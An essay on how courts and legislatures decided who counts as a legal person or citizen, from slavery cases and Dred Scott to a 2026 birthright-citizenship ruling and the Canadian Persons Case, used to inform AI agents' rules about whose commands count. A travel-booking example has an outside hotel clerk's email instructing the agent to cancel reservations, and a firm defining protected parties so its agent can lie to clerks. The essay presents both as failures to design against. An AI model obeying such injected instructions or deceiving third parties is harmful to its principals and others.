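# How courts decided who counts, and what that suggests for telling AI systems whose interests and commands count

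## Who holds rights, who gives orders and who is owed protection

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold at least some rights or duties in its own name. In modern Western law, every human being is a legal person from birth, and companies, universities and states are legal persons too. The category has changed over time. Slave-holding societies denied enslaved people most of this status, and under the English doctrine of coverture a married woman's legal identity largely merged into her husband's. The former US federal judge Katherine Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, observes that American law has never had a single definition of "person", and that people inside the category have held unequal rights.

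Designers of AI systems face a related task, because a system that acts for people needs rules about whose commands to follow and whose interests to respect. Courts and legislatures have long made such rules, and people have sometimes written or distorted them in bad faith. This history may help show which kinds of definition remain workable when people contest them and which invite abuse.

Saying that someone "counts" in law conflates three questions: whether she can hold rights, whether her acts can bind others, and whether others owe her protection. An ordinary inheritance is enough to show that they are separate.

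### An infant inherits a house

Suppose a man dies and leaves his house to his infant daughter. She can hold rights, so the house is hers. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023) notes in *Legal Personhood* that she could inherit even if her father died before her birth, provided she was later born alive. The form of her ownership varies by country. In many civil-law countries, where codes set out most private law, she owns the house directly but has no right to administer it. Many common-law countries, where judges have built up much of the law case by case, make her the beneficiary of a trust.

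A child who owns a house cannot sell it herself because she lacks legal capacity, the power to change legal relations by one's own acts. She needs a guardian, a person appointed to speak or act for someone who cannot. If the guardian is allowed to sell the house, the sale binds the child. Authority is the power to bind someone else or to give instructions that others must follow. An adult needs only capacity to sell her own house.

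Her lack of capacity does not reduce her protection. Strangers must not hurt her, and the guardian must manage the house for her benefit. If a builder carelessly drops a ladder on her, she has standing, the right to bring a claim in court, though an adult must bring it in her name.

A child's duties are harder to assign. A baby who owns a house may owe a yearly property tax that she cannot pay herself. Kurki expects that many civil-law property lawyers would still call the duty hers, but thinks this stretches the word "duty", since nobody expects the child to do anything. Kurki instead separates the child and the guardian from the set of rights and duties in the child's name, her "legal platform". The guardian runs the platform and bears its duties while the guardianship lasts, and the child receives the benefits. A child may have several representatives for different purposes. Finnish law,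 for instance, distinguishes a child's custodians from her guardians.

People can also gain legal capacity in stages. Under Finland's Act on the Freedom of Religion, custodians decide the religious affiliation of a child under 12. From 12, nobody can change it without her written consent, so she can block a change but can't yet start one herself. From 15 she can start one if her custodians agree in writing, and as an adult she decides alone.

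The term "legal capacity" has two meanings. In the civil-law tradition it means the ability to hold rights, which an infant has. Disability lawyers often use it for the power to make one's own decisions, and the UN's *General comment no. 1* (2014), on equal recognition before the law, uses it for both. The comment interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under the approach the convention was meant to replace, a third party could appoint someone to decide in a disabled person's best interests, even against her will, so a duty to protect her could easily become a reason to take away her say. The convention requires states to adopt supported decision-making instead, in which people who know her help her to decide and she may refuse the help.

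### One gate or a bundle

Until recently, nearly all scholars defined legal persons in much the same way, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View. In one version, anything that holds a right or a duty is a person. In a stricter version, a person must hold both. In a third, personhood is the capacity to hold rights, which the law must grant before it can grant any particular right. Scholars who hold any of these versions usually also divide the world into persons and things, with nothing in between.

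Some courts have reasoned in this all-or-nothing way. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), a New York appeals court considered a request for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a detained person challenges the detention, on behalf of a chimpanzee named Tommy. The judges refused, reasoning that legal personhood involves duties as well as rights, that society extends rights in exchange for responsibility, and that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. Infants cannot bear duties either, but the judges said in a footnote that human beings "collectively" can bear legal responsibility, so the ruling did not limit the rights of humans who individually cannot.

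The footnote changes the test from whether an individual can bear duties to whether that individual belongs to a species whose adults bear them. This has some merit, because testing individuals would be costly and open to abuse, and a social contract is an arrangement among a whole society. But the judges gave no reason for treating the species as the relevant group, and someone who had already decided to exclude chimpanzees and include babies would have chosen the same group.

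The judges also pointed out that New York statutes forbid people to torture animals, abandon them in public places or carry them by rail without periodic rest and food, so Tommy had some protection without being a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group that brought the case, later described the ruling as making duties a condition of personhood "for any purpose". The judges stated a narrower conclusion, that a chimpanzee is not a "person" entitled to habeas corpus. Colorado's Supreme Court was more explicit about such a limit in January 2025, when it turned down a similar petition for five elephants. Blooloop reported that the court asked only whether elephants count as persons "as that term is used in the habeas corpus statute". The court decided that they do not, and that they therefore had no standing.

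Kurki's own account, the bundle theory, compares legal personhood to ownership, which lawyers often describe as a bundle of separate rights. Someone can hold some parts of legal personhood, which Kurki calls incidents, without holding others. No fixed set is required, though the clearest examples of legal persons hold all or nearly all of them. Passive incidents, such as protection from violence, require nothing of the holder, while active ones, such as making contracts, require some understanding of what one is doing. In a typical Western legal system, the main incidents are distributed roughly as follows.

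| Incident | Infant | Adult of sound mind | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | No, though welfare laws forbid some harms |
| Owning property | Yes, directly or through a trust | Yes | Arguably, through pet trusts in some US states |
| Freedom from being owned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standing | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Usually no |
| Making contracts | Only through a representative | Yes | No |
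| Legal responsibility for harm | No | Yes | No |

A company's entries in the same rows would be different. A company can own property, make contracts and be held liable for harm, but it lacks the basic rights to life and bodily integrity, as Prall (2025) points out in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*.

Much of the case for the bundle rests on people who don't fit the all-or-nothing view. American slaves before the Civil War were property, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. A medieval outlaw lost his rights without becoming anyone's property, so he was neither a person nor a thing. Kurki also imagines a woman who may own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has a capacity for rights, but it would be odd to call her a legal person.

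Part of the disagreement is about what a right is. According to the interest theory, someone holds a right when another's duty serves her interests. According to the will theory, she holds it only if she can choose to enforce the duty or waive it. If the interest theory is correct, Tommy already had rights under the cruelty statutes, and the loosest version of the Orthodox View would make him a person, although the judges denied that he was one. The will theory is awkward too, because it implies that the infant with the house holds no rights at all, as Kurki notes in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. Kurki compromises by calling anything with a right or a duty a "legal subject" and keeping "legal person" for entities that hold a large part of the bundle.

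The theory has drawbacks, some of which Kurki concedes. It is harder to explain than a single test, and it leaves the edge of the category blurred. One rival, Raffael Fasel, keeps a single test by tying personhood only to fundamental rights. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, objects that Kurki's earlier book on the subject never explains why we need the concept of legal personhood. *Legal Personhood* contains the start of an answer. Once a lawyer knows that someone is a "natural person", the legal term for a born human being, she can infer a whole package of rights and powers without checking each one, which also makes the label worth fighting over.

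The theory describes how Western lawyers use the concept, so it doesn't settle who deserves which incidents either. Prall notes that even this description depends on a moral judgement, because Kurki holds that only beings with value in themselves can have basic rights. Kurki would limit such value to sentient beings, but someone who thinks rivers and forests also have it will disagree about which beings can have basic rights.

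The choice of theory can change the question a judge asks. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. ex rel. Happy v. Breheny* (2022), the majority in the New York Court of Appeals held that habeas corpus protects human beings and that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a "person". Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, thought personhood was irrelevant and asked only whether the law should give Happy the one right at issue. Wilson observed that judges had used habeas corpus on behalf of slaves while the law still classed them as property. Prall sees this as an application of the bundle theory, although Wilson did not invoke it and only two of the seven judges dissented. Law reformers have been more receptive to the theory. In a 2025 discussion paper quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales said that legal personality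 is often theorised as "a bundle of rights and obligations" that can differ between categories of person.

The two views of personhood can be manipulated in different ways. If personhood is a single status, whoever defines "person" controls every right that depends on it, including the right to challenge the definition in court. If it is a bundle of rights, excluding someone completely takes many separate decisions, but a government can also remove rights one at a time and attract less notice. Coverture worked somewhat like this, since a husband took his wife's moveable goods and managed her land but needed her agreement to dispose of it.

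### Whose commands an AI agent should follow

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for people, such as booking a room or sending a message, often without a human checking each step. Its designers have to decide whose commands it follows, whose interests it weighs, and what it does when these conflict. A principal is someone whose instructions an agent, human or AI, is meant to follow. A protected party is someone whose interests the agent must respect even though they don't give it instructions. An AI's principal specification is the part of its design that sets out who its principals and protected parties are and how they rank.

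Suppose an AI agent books travel for a firm's employees. The firm pays for the agent and limits hotels to $200 a night. An employee asks for a room near the station, where the cheapest costs $260. A clerk at a hotel further out emails the agent to offer a room for $190, asks for a scan of the employee's passport, and tells the agent to cancel any other reservations first.

The firm, the employee, the clerk and the company that runs the hotel can all hold rights. The agent needs to know whether the reservation belongs to the firm or the employee, because that affects who may cancel it.

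The agent takes commands from its principals, the firm and the employee. A sensible specification would rank the firm first on price and the employee first on when and where to sleep. The clerk is not a principal, so although the clerk's email may contain useful facts, its demand to cancel other reservations carries no authority, however firmly worded. Someone also has to be legally bound by the booking, and Kurki sets out a range of ways the law could treat contracts that an AI system makes. At one end, every booking counts as the act of the system's owner or operator. In the middle, the booking is the system's own, but someone else can cancel it afterwards, much as a parent might cancel a teenager's purchase. At the other end, the system contracts with full independence. Under the first arrangement, the firm could be bound by a booking that nobody there wanted, so it has a strong reason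 to specify carefully whom the agent obeys.

The clerk is still a protected party, so the agent should not invent a rival offer to get a discount, even if the employee tells it to. The employee needs protection too, sometimes from the firm, the other principal, which might instruct the agent to report whom she meets in the evening. If she travels with a baby, the baby gives no orders and pays for nothing, but an agent that books a room with no space for a cot has done its job badly. A specification that listed only principals would leave out the clerk and the baby, while treating everyone with interests as a principal would let the clerk cancel the employee's other room.

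A specification can also fail because someone designs it to fail. Gerrymandering a category means drawing its boundary to produce a result wanted for other reasons. The name comes from drawing electoral districts to favour one side, and the boundary may look neutral to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. Suppose the firm wants its agent to bluff hotels into discounts. It can allow this without writing "lie to clerks" by defining protected parties as "employees and customers of the firm", which sounds generous but leaves out the hotel clerk. Identity checks can catch impersonation, where a clerk pretends to write from the firm's travel department and so lies about which side of the boundary he is on, but they can't correct a boundary that its own author put in the wrong place.

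The cases below were chosen because a different kind of body decided who counted in each. Judges ruled on who could be a citizen or a person, legislatures rewrote voting qualifications and moved city limits, and private companies now write the rules for their own AI models. If the same weakness recurs across such different bodies, it is less likely to be the fault of any one of them. Most of the legal cases come from common-law countries, though, which limits what they can show. The New York judges in Tommy's case had no statutory definition of "person" to apply, so they looked for one in earlier decisions. Where a civil code already defines who can hold rights and who can exercise them, judges may have less room to stretch or narrow the word, and the pressure to do so may fall on whoever drafts the code.

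## Slavery and citizenship in the United States, from Dred Scott to Trump v. Barbara

The US Constitution of 1787 used the word "citizen" without defining it and provided for slavery without using the word "slave". Judges therefore had to decide what these omissions meant for Black Americans, most of whom were property under state law. Congress and the states added a definition of citizenship in 1868, in the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the Supreme Court justices still disagreed about whom that definition covers.

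### Property in one case, a person in the next

In North Carolina in the 1820s, John Mann hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner, Elizabeth Jones. Murray's article *State v. Mann* recounts that Mann whipped Lydia for a trivial offence and shot her when she tried to get away. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1829.

Judge Thomas Ruffin reasoned that a hirer had the same authority as an owner during the hire, and that no owner was known to have been prosecuted for beating his own slave. Lawyers had compared masters with parents and tutors, whose power over a child the law limits. Ruffin rejected the comparison because a parent governs for the child's good, whereas slavery exists for the master's profit. Nobody would labour on those terms, he wrote, unless the master's power was "absolute". He added that everyone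 must repudiate this as a moral principle, but he left any change to the legislature. The criminal law of assault therefore gave Lydia no protection from the man who controlled her, although under an earlier ruling a stranger who beat her could still have faced prosecution. Ruffin also left open Jones's civil claim against Mann for any lasting loss of Lydia's value.

Judges were more willing to treat a slave as a person when the slave was accused of a crime. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a case in the federal circuit court in Virginia, an enslaved woman had been convicted of stealing a letter from the mail under a statute that set a prison term of two to ten years for "any person" who did so. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, her lawyer argued that someone who was legally property was not a "person" under the statute. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who heard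 the case, refused to set the sentence aside. He held that the Constitution recognises slaves both as persons and as property, and that "person" in an act of Congress can include them unless the act's purpose indicates otherwise. That exception let judges decide statute by statute whether "person" included slaves.

Slaveholders also gained from the word "persons" in the Constitution's three-fifths clause. The clause based each state's seats in the House of Representatives on its number of free people, excluding "Indians not taxed", plus three-fifths of "all other Persons", meaning slaves. A state with 150,000 free people and 100,000 slaves would be counted as having 210,000 people. At one seat for every 30,000 people, the most generous ratio the Constitution allowed, it could have seven seats instead of five. It would also gain two presidential electors, because a state has as many electors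 as members of Congress.

The same figure set a state's share of direct taxes, so in theory slaveholding states paid for their extra seats, but Congress seldom levied such taxes. James Madison defended the fraction in 1788 by arguing that the law already treated slaves as partly persons and partly property. This might explain a fraction, but it doesn't explain why the fraction should add to slaveholders' political power. Enslaved people could not vote, and the more of them a state held, the more seats it received, so they would have been better off if the clause had counted them as zero. The Fourteenth Amendment later replaced the fraction with a full count, which gave Southern states still more seats even after they had shut most Black voters out of elections.

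### Taney's argument and Curtis's answer

Dred Scott, a Black man held in slavery in Missouri, sued for his freedom after living with his owner in places where slavery was illegal. He brought the case in a federal court, which could hear it only as a dispute between "Citizens of different States". Scott said that he was a citizen of Missouri and that the defendant, John Sandford, was a citizen of New York. His lawyers argued that for this purpose he needed only a domicile in Missouri, meaning a permanent legal home. If no Black person descended from slaves could be a citizen, the court had no power to hear his case.

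In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled against Scott by seven votes to two. Taney, who wrote the Court's opinion two years before he ruled on Amy, treated "people of the United States" and "citizens" as two names for the political community that had adopted the Constitution. He took its membership to have been fixed at the founding. A state could grant a freed man the rights of a citizen within its borders, but it could not make him a member of the national community or oblige other states to accept him. Taney said that the descendants of enslaved Africans had not belonged to that community at the founding, because white Americans of the time saw them as "a subordinate and inferior class of beings", whether enslaved or free.

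Taney's evidence was mainly a list of discriminatory laws. Colonial Maryland and Massachusetts had punished marriages between Black and white people. Congress's 1790 naturalisation law let a foreigner become a citizen only if they were a "free white person". The Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808 and required the return of people who escaped slavery. Taney also argued that "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence could not have included Black people, since the slaveholders who signed it would then have been condemning themselves. He thought the slave states would never have joined a union in which Black citizens were free to enter any state, speak in public and carry arms.

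Taney admitted that the people he was excluding were born in the country and owed it allegiance. As Chief Justice John Roberts points out in *Barbara*, those were the conditions for citizenship under the common law. To exclude these people anyway, Taney had to read an unwritten racial condition into the word "citizen", which the Constitution left undefined.

Justice Benjamin Curtis, in dissent, applied Taney's own test, membership at the founding, and argued that some free Black men had met it. When the states ratified the Articles of Confederation, the constitution before the present one, free Black men with the required qualifications could vote in New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina. Some of them could therefore have voted on whether to adopt the Constitution. In 1778 South Carolina had proposed adding the word "white" to a clause of the Articles that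 protected "free inhabitants", but the states rejected the change. Curtis also argued that unequal rights did not disprove citizenship, since women and children were citizens but could not vote.

This is a strong reply, because Taney's argument needed universal exclusion and Curtis had found exceptions in five of the thirteen states. But Curtis's own rule would have let a slave state deny citizenship to its free Black residents. He thought that each state decided which free people born there were its citizens, and that state citizenship made them citizens of the United States. Some Southern courts were already excluding free Black people. Roberts quotes an 1822 Kentucky decision that held that a man's rights and privileges, not his birthplace, made him a citizen. Under that test, a state could take away someone's rights and then cite their absence as proof that he had never been a citizen.

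### A definition that Congress could not repeal

The common-law rule that Taney abandoned is called *jus soli*, "right of the soil". English judges reasoned that a king owed protection to anyone born in territory he controlled, and that the child owed him allegiance in return. A foreign mother could give birth in England and leave the next day, and her child would still be the king's subject. The narrow exceptions covered the children of ambassadors, whom the law treated as though they had never left home, and children born in places an enemy held.

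Republicans in Congress returned to this rule after the Civil War. Senator Lyman Trumbull first proposed to make citizens of "all persons of African descent born in the United States". The next day he replaced this with a version that covered all persons born in the country and "not subject to any foreign power". That version, with an exclusion for "Indians not taxed", became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866. When a colleague asked whether it would make citizens of the children of Chinese and Roma parents, Trumbull said "Undoubtedly". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring in *Barbara*, observes that the dissenters might have had a good case if Trumbull's first draft had survived.

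A statute was not secure enough, however. Taney had been interpreting the Constitution, so opponents of the Act could argue that Congress had no power to contradict him. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the Act partly on constitutional grounds. Congress overrode the veto, but a hostile court might still strike the Act down, and a later majority could repeal it. An amendment would be harder to undo, because reversing it would require the same two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states needed to adopt it. Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the new wording, said he wanted the question "beyond the legislative power".

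The Citizenship Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, makes everyone "born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof" a citizen of the United States and of the state where they live. Under Curtis's rule, a state could withhold national citizenship. The clause ended that by making national citizenship independent of state citizenship. It also gave the word "citizen", previously undefined, a two-part test. Few people could argue about where a child was born, so later disputes were mostly about the meaning of "subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

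### Elk, Wong Kim Ark and the exceptions

John Elk was born into a Native American tribe and later left it to live in Omaha, Nebraska, where an official refused to register him as a voter. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884) the Supreme Court held that he was not a citizen. Justice Horace Gray wrote that Elk had owed "immediate allegiance" to his tribe at birth, and that the children of tribal members were in the same position as the children of ambassadors. Elk could not become a citizen just by leaving his tribe. Congress had applied federal criminal law in tribal territory since 1817, so tribal members were subject to federal jurisdiction in the ordinary sense, but the ruling read the Fourteenth Amendment's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction thereof" more narrowly for them. Congress made all Native Americans born in the country citizens by statute in 1924.

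Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco in 1873 to Chinese parents, whom federal law barred from naturalisation. When he returned from a visit to China as a young man, officials refused to let him land, saying he was not a citizen. In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), the justices ruled six to two that he was. Gray, again writing for the Court, held that the clause had adopted the common-law rule. He read "jurisdiction" as Chief Justice John Marshall had in *Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812), to mean a nation's full power within its own territory, from which private visitors are not exempt. He listed four exceptions: children of foreign rulers or their ministers, children born on foreign public ships, children of enemies occupying American territory, and children of tribal members.

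Gray also noted that if having foreign parents barred people from citizenship, thousands of people with English, Irish or German parents would lose a citizenship that nobody had doubted. But in summing up the decision, he described Wong's parents as having a "permanent domicil and residence" in the United States. A central issue 128 years later was whether those words limited the ruling or merely described the facts.

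Domicile had already been used as a reason for exclusion. In the 1880s the legal scholar Francis Wharton argued that only the children of domiciled parents were subject to the jurisdiction of the United States, and that the Chinese "as a population" could not be domiciled there. Government lawyers made a similar claim against Wong. They and Wharton used domicile as a proxy rule, which substitutes a neutral-looking trait for one that may not be named. Justice Clarence Thomas objects in *Barbara* that anyone wanting to exclude Chinese children would have picked a different test, because many Chinese families had already settled. His objection would be persuasive if officials had asked each family about its plans, but Wharton presumed the same answer for all of them.

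### Executive Order 14160

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14160. It told federal agencies not to recognise the citizenship of a child born in the United States if the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. A president cannot amend the Constitution, so Trump presented the order as an interpretation of it, under which these children were not "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States.

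Several parents sued, some in their children's names, and a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked enforcement of the order against a nationwide class of affected children. Unlike Scott, the children did not have to be citizens for a federal court to hear their case, because it arose under the Constitution and federal law.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Jackson. He gave "jurisdiction" its ordinary meaning of a nation's power to govern people within its territory. Tourists and people who entered illegally must obey American law, so their children satisfy both parts of the test at birth. He found the same rule in the common law and in *Wong Kim Ark*.

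The government accepted that citizenship had once followed from being born under the sovereign's protection, but argued that Americans had since come to require a stronger allegiance, based on the parents' domicile. Roberts replied that its lawyers had dated this change to the late eighteenth century, the early nineteenth and the years after the Civil War, and that nobody at the time had announced it. He added that the order's key words, such as "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary", do not appear in the clause. The drafters mentioned residence, but only to determine which state a citizen belongs to.

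### The case for a narrower reading

Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that "jurisdiction" had a fuller meaning in the law of the time. A government could punish a visitor's crimes, but the visitor's home government usually controlled their marriage, inheritance and personal taxes, and protected them abroad. Some nineteenth-century judges therefore described people who were present in a state but domiciled elsewhere as not "subject to our jurisdiction". On this view, citizens are the people who have made the country their home, and birthplace was a convenient sign of domicile because few pregnant women then crossed an ocean for a short visit.

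Thomas also had evidence from Congress. Trumbull told the Senate that it had no right to make citizens of "persons temporarily resident" in the country, and he dropped a draft based on "owing allegiance" to the United States because visitors owed it some allegiance. After 1868, federal officials sometimes denied citizenship to the children of foreigners who had not settled in the country. Thomas had a good answer to the point about missing words, too. The clause doesn't mention the majority's exceptions either, and those also depend on the parents, since a diplomat's child is excluded because of the parent's position.

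This shows that some lawmakers and officials held the view that Thomas attributes to the clause, but it is less clear that they wrote that view into it. Roberts counted more statements in the debates that endorsed the common-law rule than opposed it, and found some of the contrary ones tentative. One congressman, for example, said only that "it may be" that the children of temporary visitors fell outside the 1866 Act. Many of the official refusals date from the mid-1880s or later, when the State Department had changed its position.

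Justice Samuel Alito relied more heavily on the 1866 Act. The same Congress had written the Act and the amendment within six months, and had written the amendment partly to protect the Act, so it would be odd if their definitions differed. He concluded that the amendment required a person to be subject only to American jurisdiction at birth, which ruled out anyone "subject to any foreign power." Trumbull had told the Senate that the amendment's jurisdiction phrase meant "Not owing allegiance to anybody else." Alito's reading makes better sense of *Elk* than the majority's, because tribal members had to obey both federal and tribal law. Roberts explained *Elk* by saying that the United States had ceded part of its jurisdiction to the tribes, as it does for foreign diplomats, but had ceded none over private visitors.

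Most children of nineteenth-century immigrants, including Wong Kim Ark, would have failed Alito's test, because many countries give their nationality to children born abroad to their nationals. Alito avoided that result by treating parents as free of foreign power if they had settled lawfully and done everything they could to become Americans. Roberts found no basis for this exception in the text, and Gray did not rely on anything like it in 1898.

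Justice Brett Kavanaugh also voted against the order, but only because it broke a federal statute. Congress had copied the clause's wording into nationality statutes in 1940 and 1952, after *Wong Kim Ark* had settled its meaning, and officials had applied the statute that way until 2025. On the Constitution, he sided with the dissenters. He argued that courts apply old rights to new inventions such as the car and the internet, so they should also be able to recognise new exceptions, and that large-scale illegal immigration was largely unknown in 1868. The only common feature he could find in Gray's four exceptions was that the parents were citizens of other nations. Roberts pointed out that this was also true of Wong's parents.

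The four approaches would give different answers for a child born in the United States to two foreign parents who are not diplomats:

| Does the Constitution guarantee citizenship? | Parents settled lawfully | Parents settled unlawfully | Parents visiting briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, for five justices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thomas and Gorsuch | Yes | Left open, though Gorsuch leaned towards yes | No |
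| Alito | Yes, if they did all they could to become citizens | Usually no | Usually no |
| Kavanaugh | Yes, at least on the facts of *Wong Kim Ark* | No | No |

### What the birthplace rule protected

Under the majority's rule, a birth certificate settles nearly every case. Under the order, an official would also need to know both parents' legal status on the day of the birth, and under Thomas's test the official might have to judge whether the parents intended to stay. Even the children of citizens would need more than a certificate showing where they were born. Thomas answered that courts use domicile all the time, and that Roberts had not said what happens to a child with one citizen parent and one diplomat parent. Roberts did leave that question open, but it affects few families, whereas a dispute about intentions could arise for almost any child of foreigners.

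Place of birth is also a hard test for a hostile official to manipulate. A government can take away a group's rights, as the slave states did, or bar it from naturalisation, as Congress did with Chinese immigrants, but neither changes where the group's children were born. A test of domicile or allegiance is easier to turn against an unpopular group, because someone has to decide what its members intend or whom they are loyal to.

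The rule's main drawback, as Alito set out, is that a child whose mother flies home days after the birth keeps American citizenship for life, even if the child grows up abroad and hostile to the United States. The rule also leaves out a baby who arrives at a month old and never lives anywhere else. Congress can grant such children citizenship by statute, as it has for children born abroad to American parents, but on the majority's reading it cannot take citizenship away from anyone the clause includes.

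But the wording still had to be enforced, and in the 1880s officials denied citizenship to some American-born children under the same text that protects such children now. Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* traces the modern dispute to the exceptions for diplomats and tribes. Everyone accepted these exceptions, but the drafters had not listed them in the clause, so each dissenter could propose a principle that explained them and then extend it to more children. A short list of exceptions in the text would have made that harder, but it would also have fixed in the Constitution an exclusion of Native Americans that Congress later ended by statute.

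### How close the vote was

Most commentators reported the decision as 5–4, which was the vote on whether the Constitution protects all the children covered by the order. The Court held the order unlawful by 6–3, with Kavanaugh as the sixth vote because he found that it violated the statute.

Just Security gives a third count, at least 7–2, on the order's central provision, which concerns mothers who were in the country unlawfully. Most of these women live in the United States and intend to stay. That is the traditional test of domicile, so most of their children should be citizens even under Thomas's theory. Gorsuch came close to saying so when he asked where such parents could be domiciled if not in the United States. But Thomas expressly left the question for a later case, so the seventh vote is a prediction from his reasoning. He could still accept the government's argument that nobody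 can acquire a domicile without permission to stay. Four justices rejected any general constitutional guarantee of citizenship for the children of short-term visitors.

Kavanaugh also wrote that a statute creating the order's exceptions "would pass constitutional muster". On 9 July 2026 Representative John McGuire of Virginia introduced a bill to enact them, and other members of Congress introduced at least two similar bills five days later. Just Security argues that Kavanaugh might not vote to uphold such a law, because he did not argue for overruling *Wong Kim Ark*, and a court upholding the law would have to overrule *Barbara* as well. But his sentence about a statute is hard to read as anything but encouragement to Congress.

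The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the other route, a constitutional amendment, which would need the same large majorities as the amendment of 1868. Congress therefore cannot repeal the clause by an ordinary vote, but an ordinary statute and five justices willing to overrule *Barbara* would be enough to change how it is interpreted.

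## Whether "person" covers women and "child" covers embryos

Legal disputes over who counts often depend on a general word, such as "person" or "child", in a law whose drafters may never have thought about the group in question. Judges can ask what the drafters expected, what the word ordinarily means, or what the law was for, and the answers may differ. In 1929 a court in London ruled that "persons" in Canada's constitution included women, which allowed them to sit in the Senate. In 2024 Alabama's highest court held that "child" in an 1872 statute covered frozen embryos. Many people who welcome the first ruling object to the second, so comparing them helps readers judge a method of interpretation separately from whether they like its results.

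### Citizens without a vote

Two sets of common-law rules limited what women could do. The first, coverture, gave husbands control of most of their wives' legal powers. It did not affect single women, who could own property, make contracts and sue in their own names. Nineteenth-century legislatures gradually dismantled coverture, mainly by letting wives keep their own property. The second set barred all women from voting, sitting in Parliament or serving as judges, and it survived the property reforms.

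In October 1872 Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis, Missouri. The state constitution gave the vote to "every male citizen", and the registrar turned her away. She sued, and her husband joined the lawsuit because Missouri did not let a married woman sue alone. According to the National Constitution Center, hundreds of women took part in the same campaign between 1868 and 1875. They argued that the Fourteenth Amendment had made them citizens, that it protected the "privileges or immunities" of citizens, and that voting was one of those privileges.

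In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not give women the vote. Chief Justice Morrison Waite accepted that women were persons and had been citizens even before the amendment. But he took citizenship to mean membership of a nation "and nothing more". No state had let all its citizens vote at the founding, and by the 1870s several states let some immigrants vote before they became citizens. Waite reasoned that if the drafters had meant to give every citizen the vote, they would have said so expressly.

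Waite's best evidence came from the amendments. The Fourteenth reduced a state's seats in Congress if it denied the vote to "male inhabitants", which would have been odd if the same amendment had given women the vote. The Fifteenth, ratified in 1870, forbade states to deny the vote because of race, which would have been pointless if every citizen could already vote. His appeal to nearly ninety years of practice was weaker, because it let states that had always excluded women cite that exclusion as a reason to continue it. FindLaw notes that the decision remained law until the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920.

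In Britain the word "person" was in dispute. An 1868 statute let "every person" on the register of a Scottish university's general council vote for the university's member of Parliament, if that person was of full age and "not subject to any legal incapacity". The universities later admitted women to degrees, which put their names on the register. Jessie Chrystal Macmillan, Margaret Nairn and three other graduates asked for voting papers in 1906, and the registrar at Edinburgh refused, according to the National Records of Scotland's *Jessie Chrystal Macmillan*. The first judge to hear their case ruled against them. According to the University of Edinburgh, he explained that the law excused women from voting chiefly out of respect for them.

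The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their appeal in December 1908. In *Nairn v University of St Andrews*, Lord Loreburn wrote that he would need "a convincing demonstration" before believing that Parliament had made such a momentous change "by so furtive a process". This is a fair point about what Parliament expected in 1868, but it doesn't explain why "every person" should mean "every man". The phrase "legal incapacity" gave the judges a better reason, because the common law treated being a woman as an incapacity to vote.

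### Five women and the Canadian Senate

The British North America Act of 1867, a British statute, served as Canada's constitution. Section 24 required the Governor General to summon "qualified persons" to the Senate, the appointed upper house. By the 1920s women could vote and stand in federal elections, but no government had made a woman a senator. In August 1927 Emily Murphy, a magistrate in Alberta, and four other women petitioned the government to ask the Supreme Court of Canada whether a woman could be appointed to the Senate. One of the five, Irene Parlby, already sat in Alberta's cabinet.

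In April 1928 all five judges ruled against the women. Chief Justice Francis Anglin, whose reasoning three colleagues largely shared, held that the Act should still mean what a court would have taken it to mean in 1867, when the common law barred women from public office. Relying on *Nairn* and similar cases, he would not assume that Parliament had made so large a change with a general word, and he required clear language. Justice Lyman Duff rejected this presumption but thought the Act itself pointed to men. Senators had to own land, for example, and he thought Parliament would have worded that requirement differently if it had been thinking of married women.

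The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the court in London that heard final appeals from the British Empire. In *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929), usually called the Persons Case, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Sankey, wrote that the word "person" could include both sexes, and that to anyone who asked why it should include women, "the obvious answer is why should it not". This shifted the burden of proof to opponents, who had to find an exclusion in the Act.

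Sankey found evidence that "persons" included women. Section 133 let "any person" use English or French in certain courts, and Parliament could hardly have meant to give only men that choice. Two other sections gave the vote to every "male British subject", so the drafters wrote "male" when they meant only men. He read "qualified persons" as a reference to the list of qualifications in section 23, which did not mention sex. That list also let him distinguish *Nairn*, where the voting statute mentioned "legal incapacity" without defining it, so judges had to turn to the common law. As for Duff's worry about property, a statute of Upper Canada had already let a woman who married after May 1859 hold land "notwithstanding her coverture".

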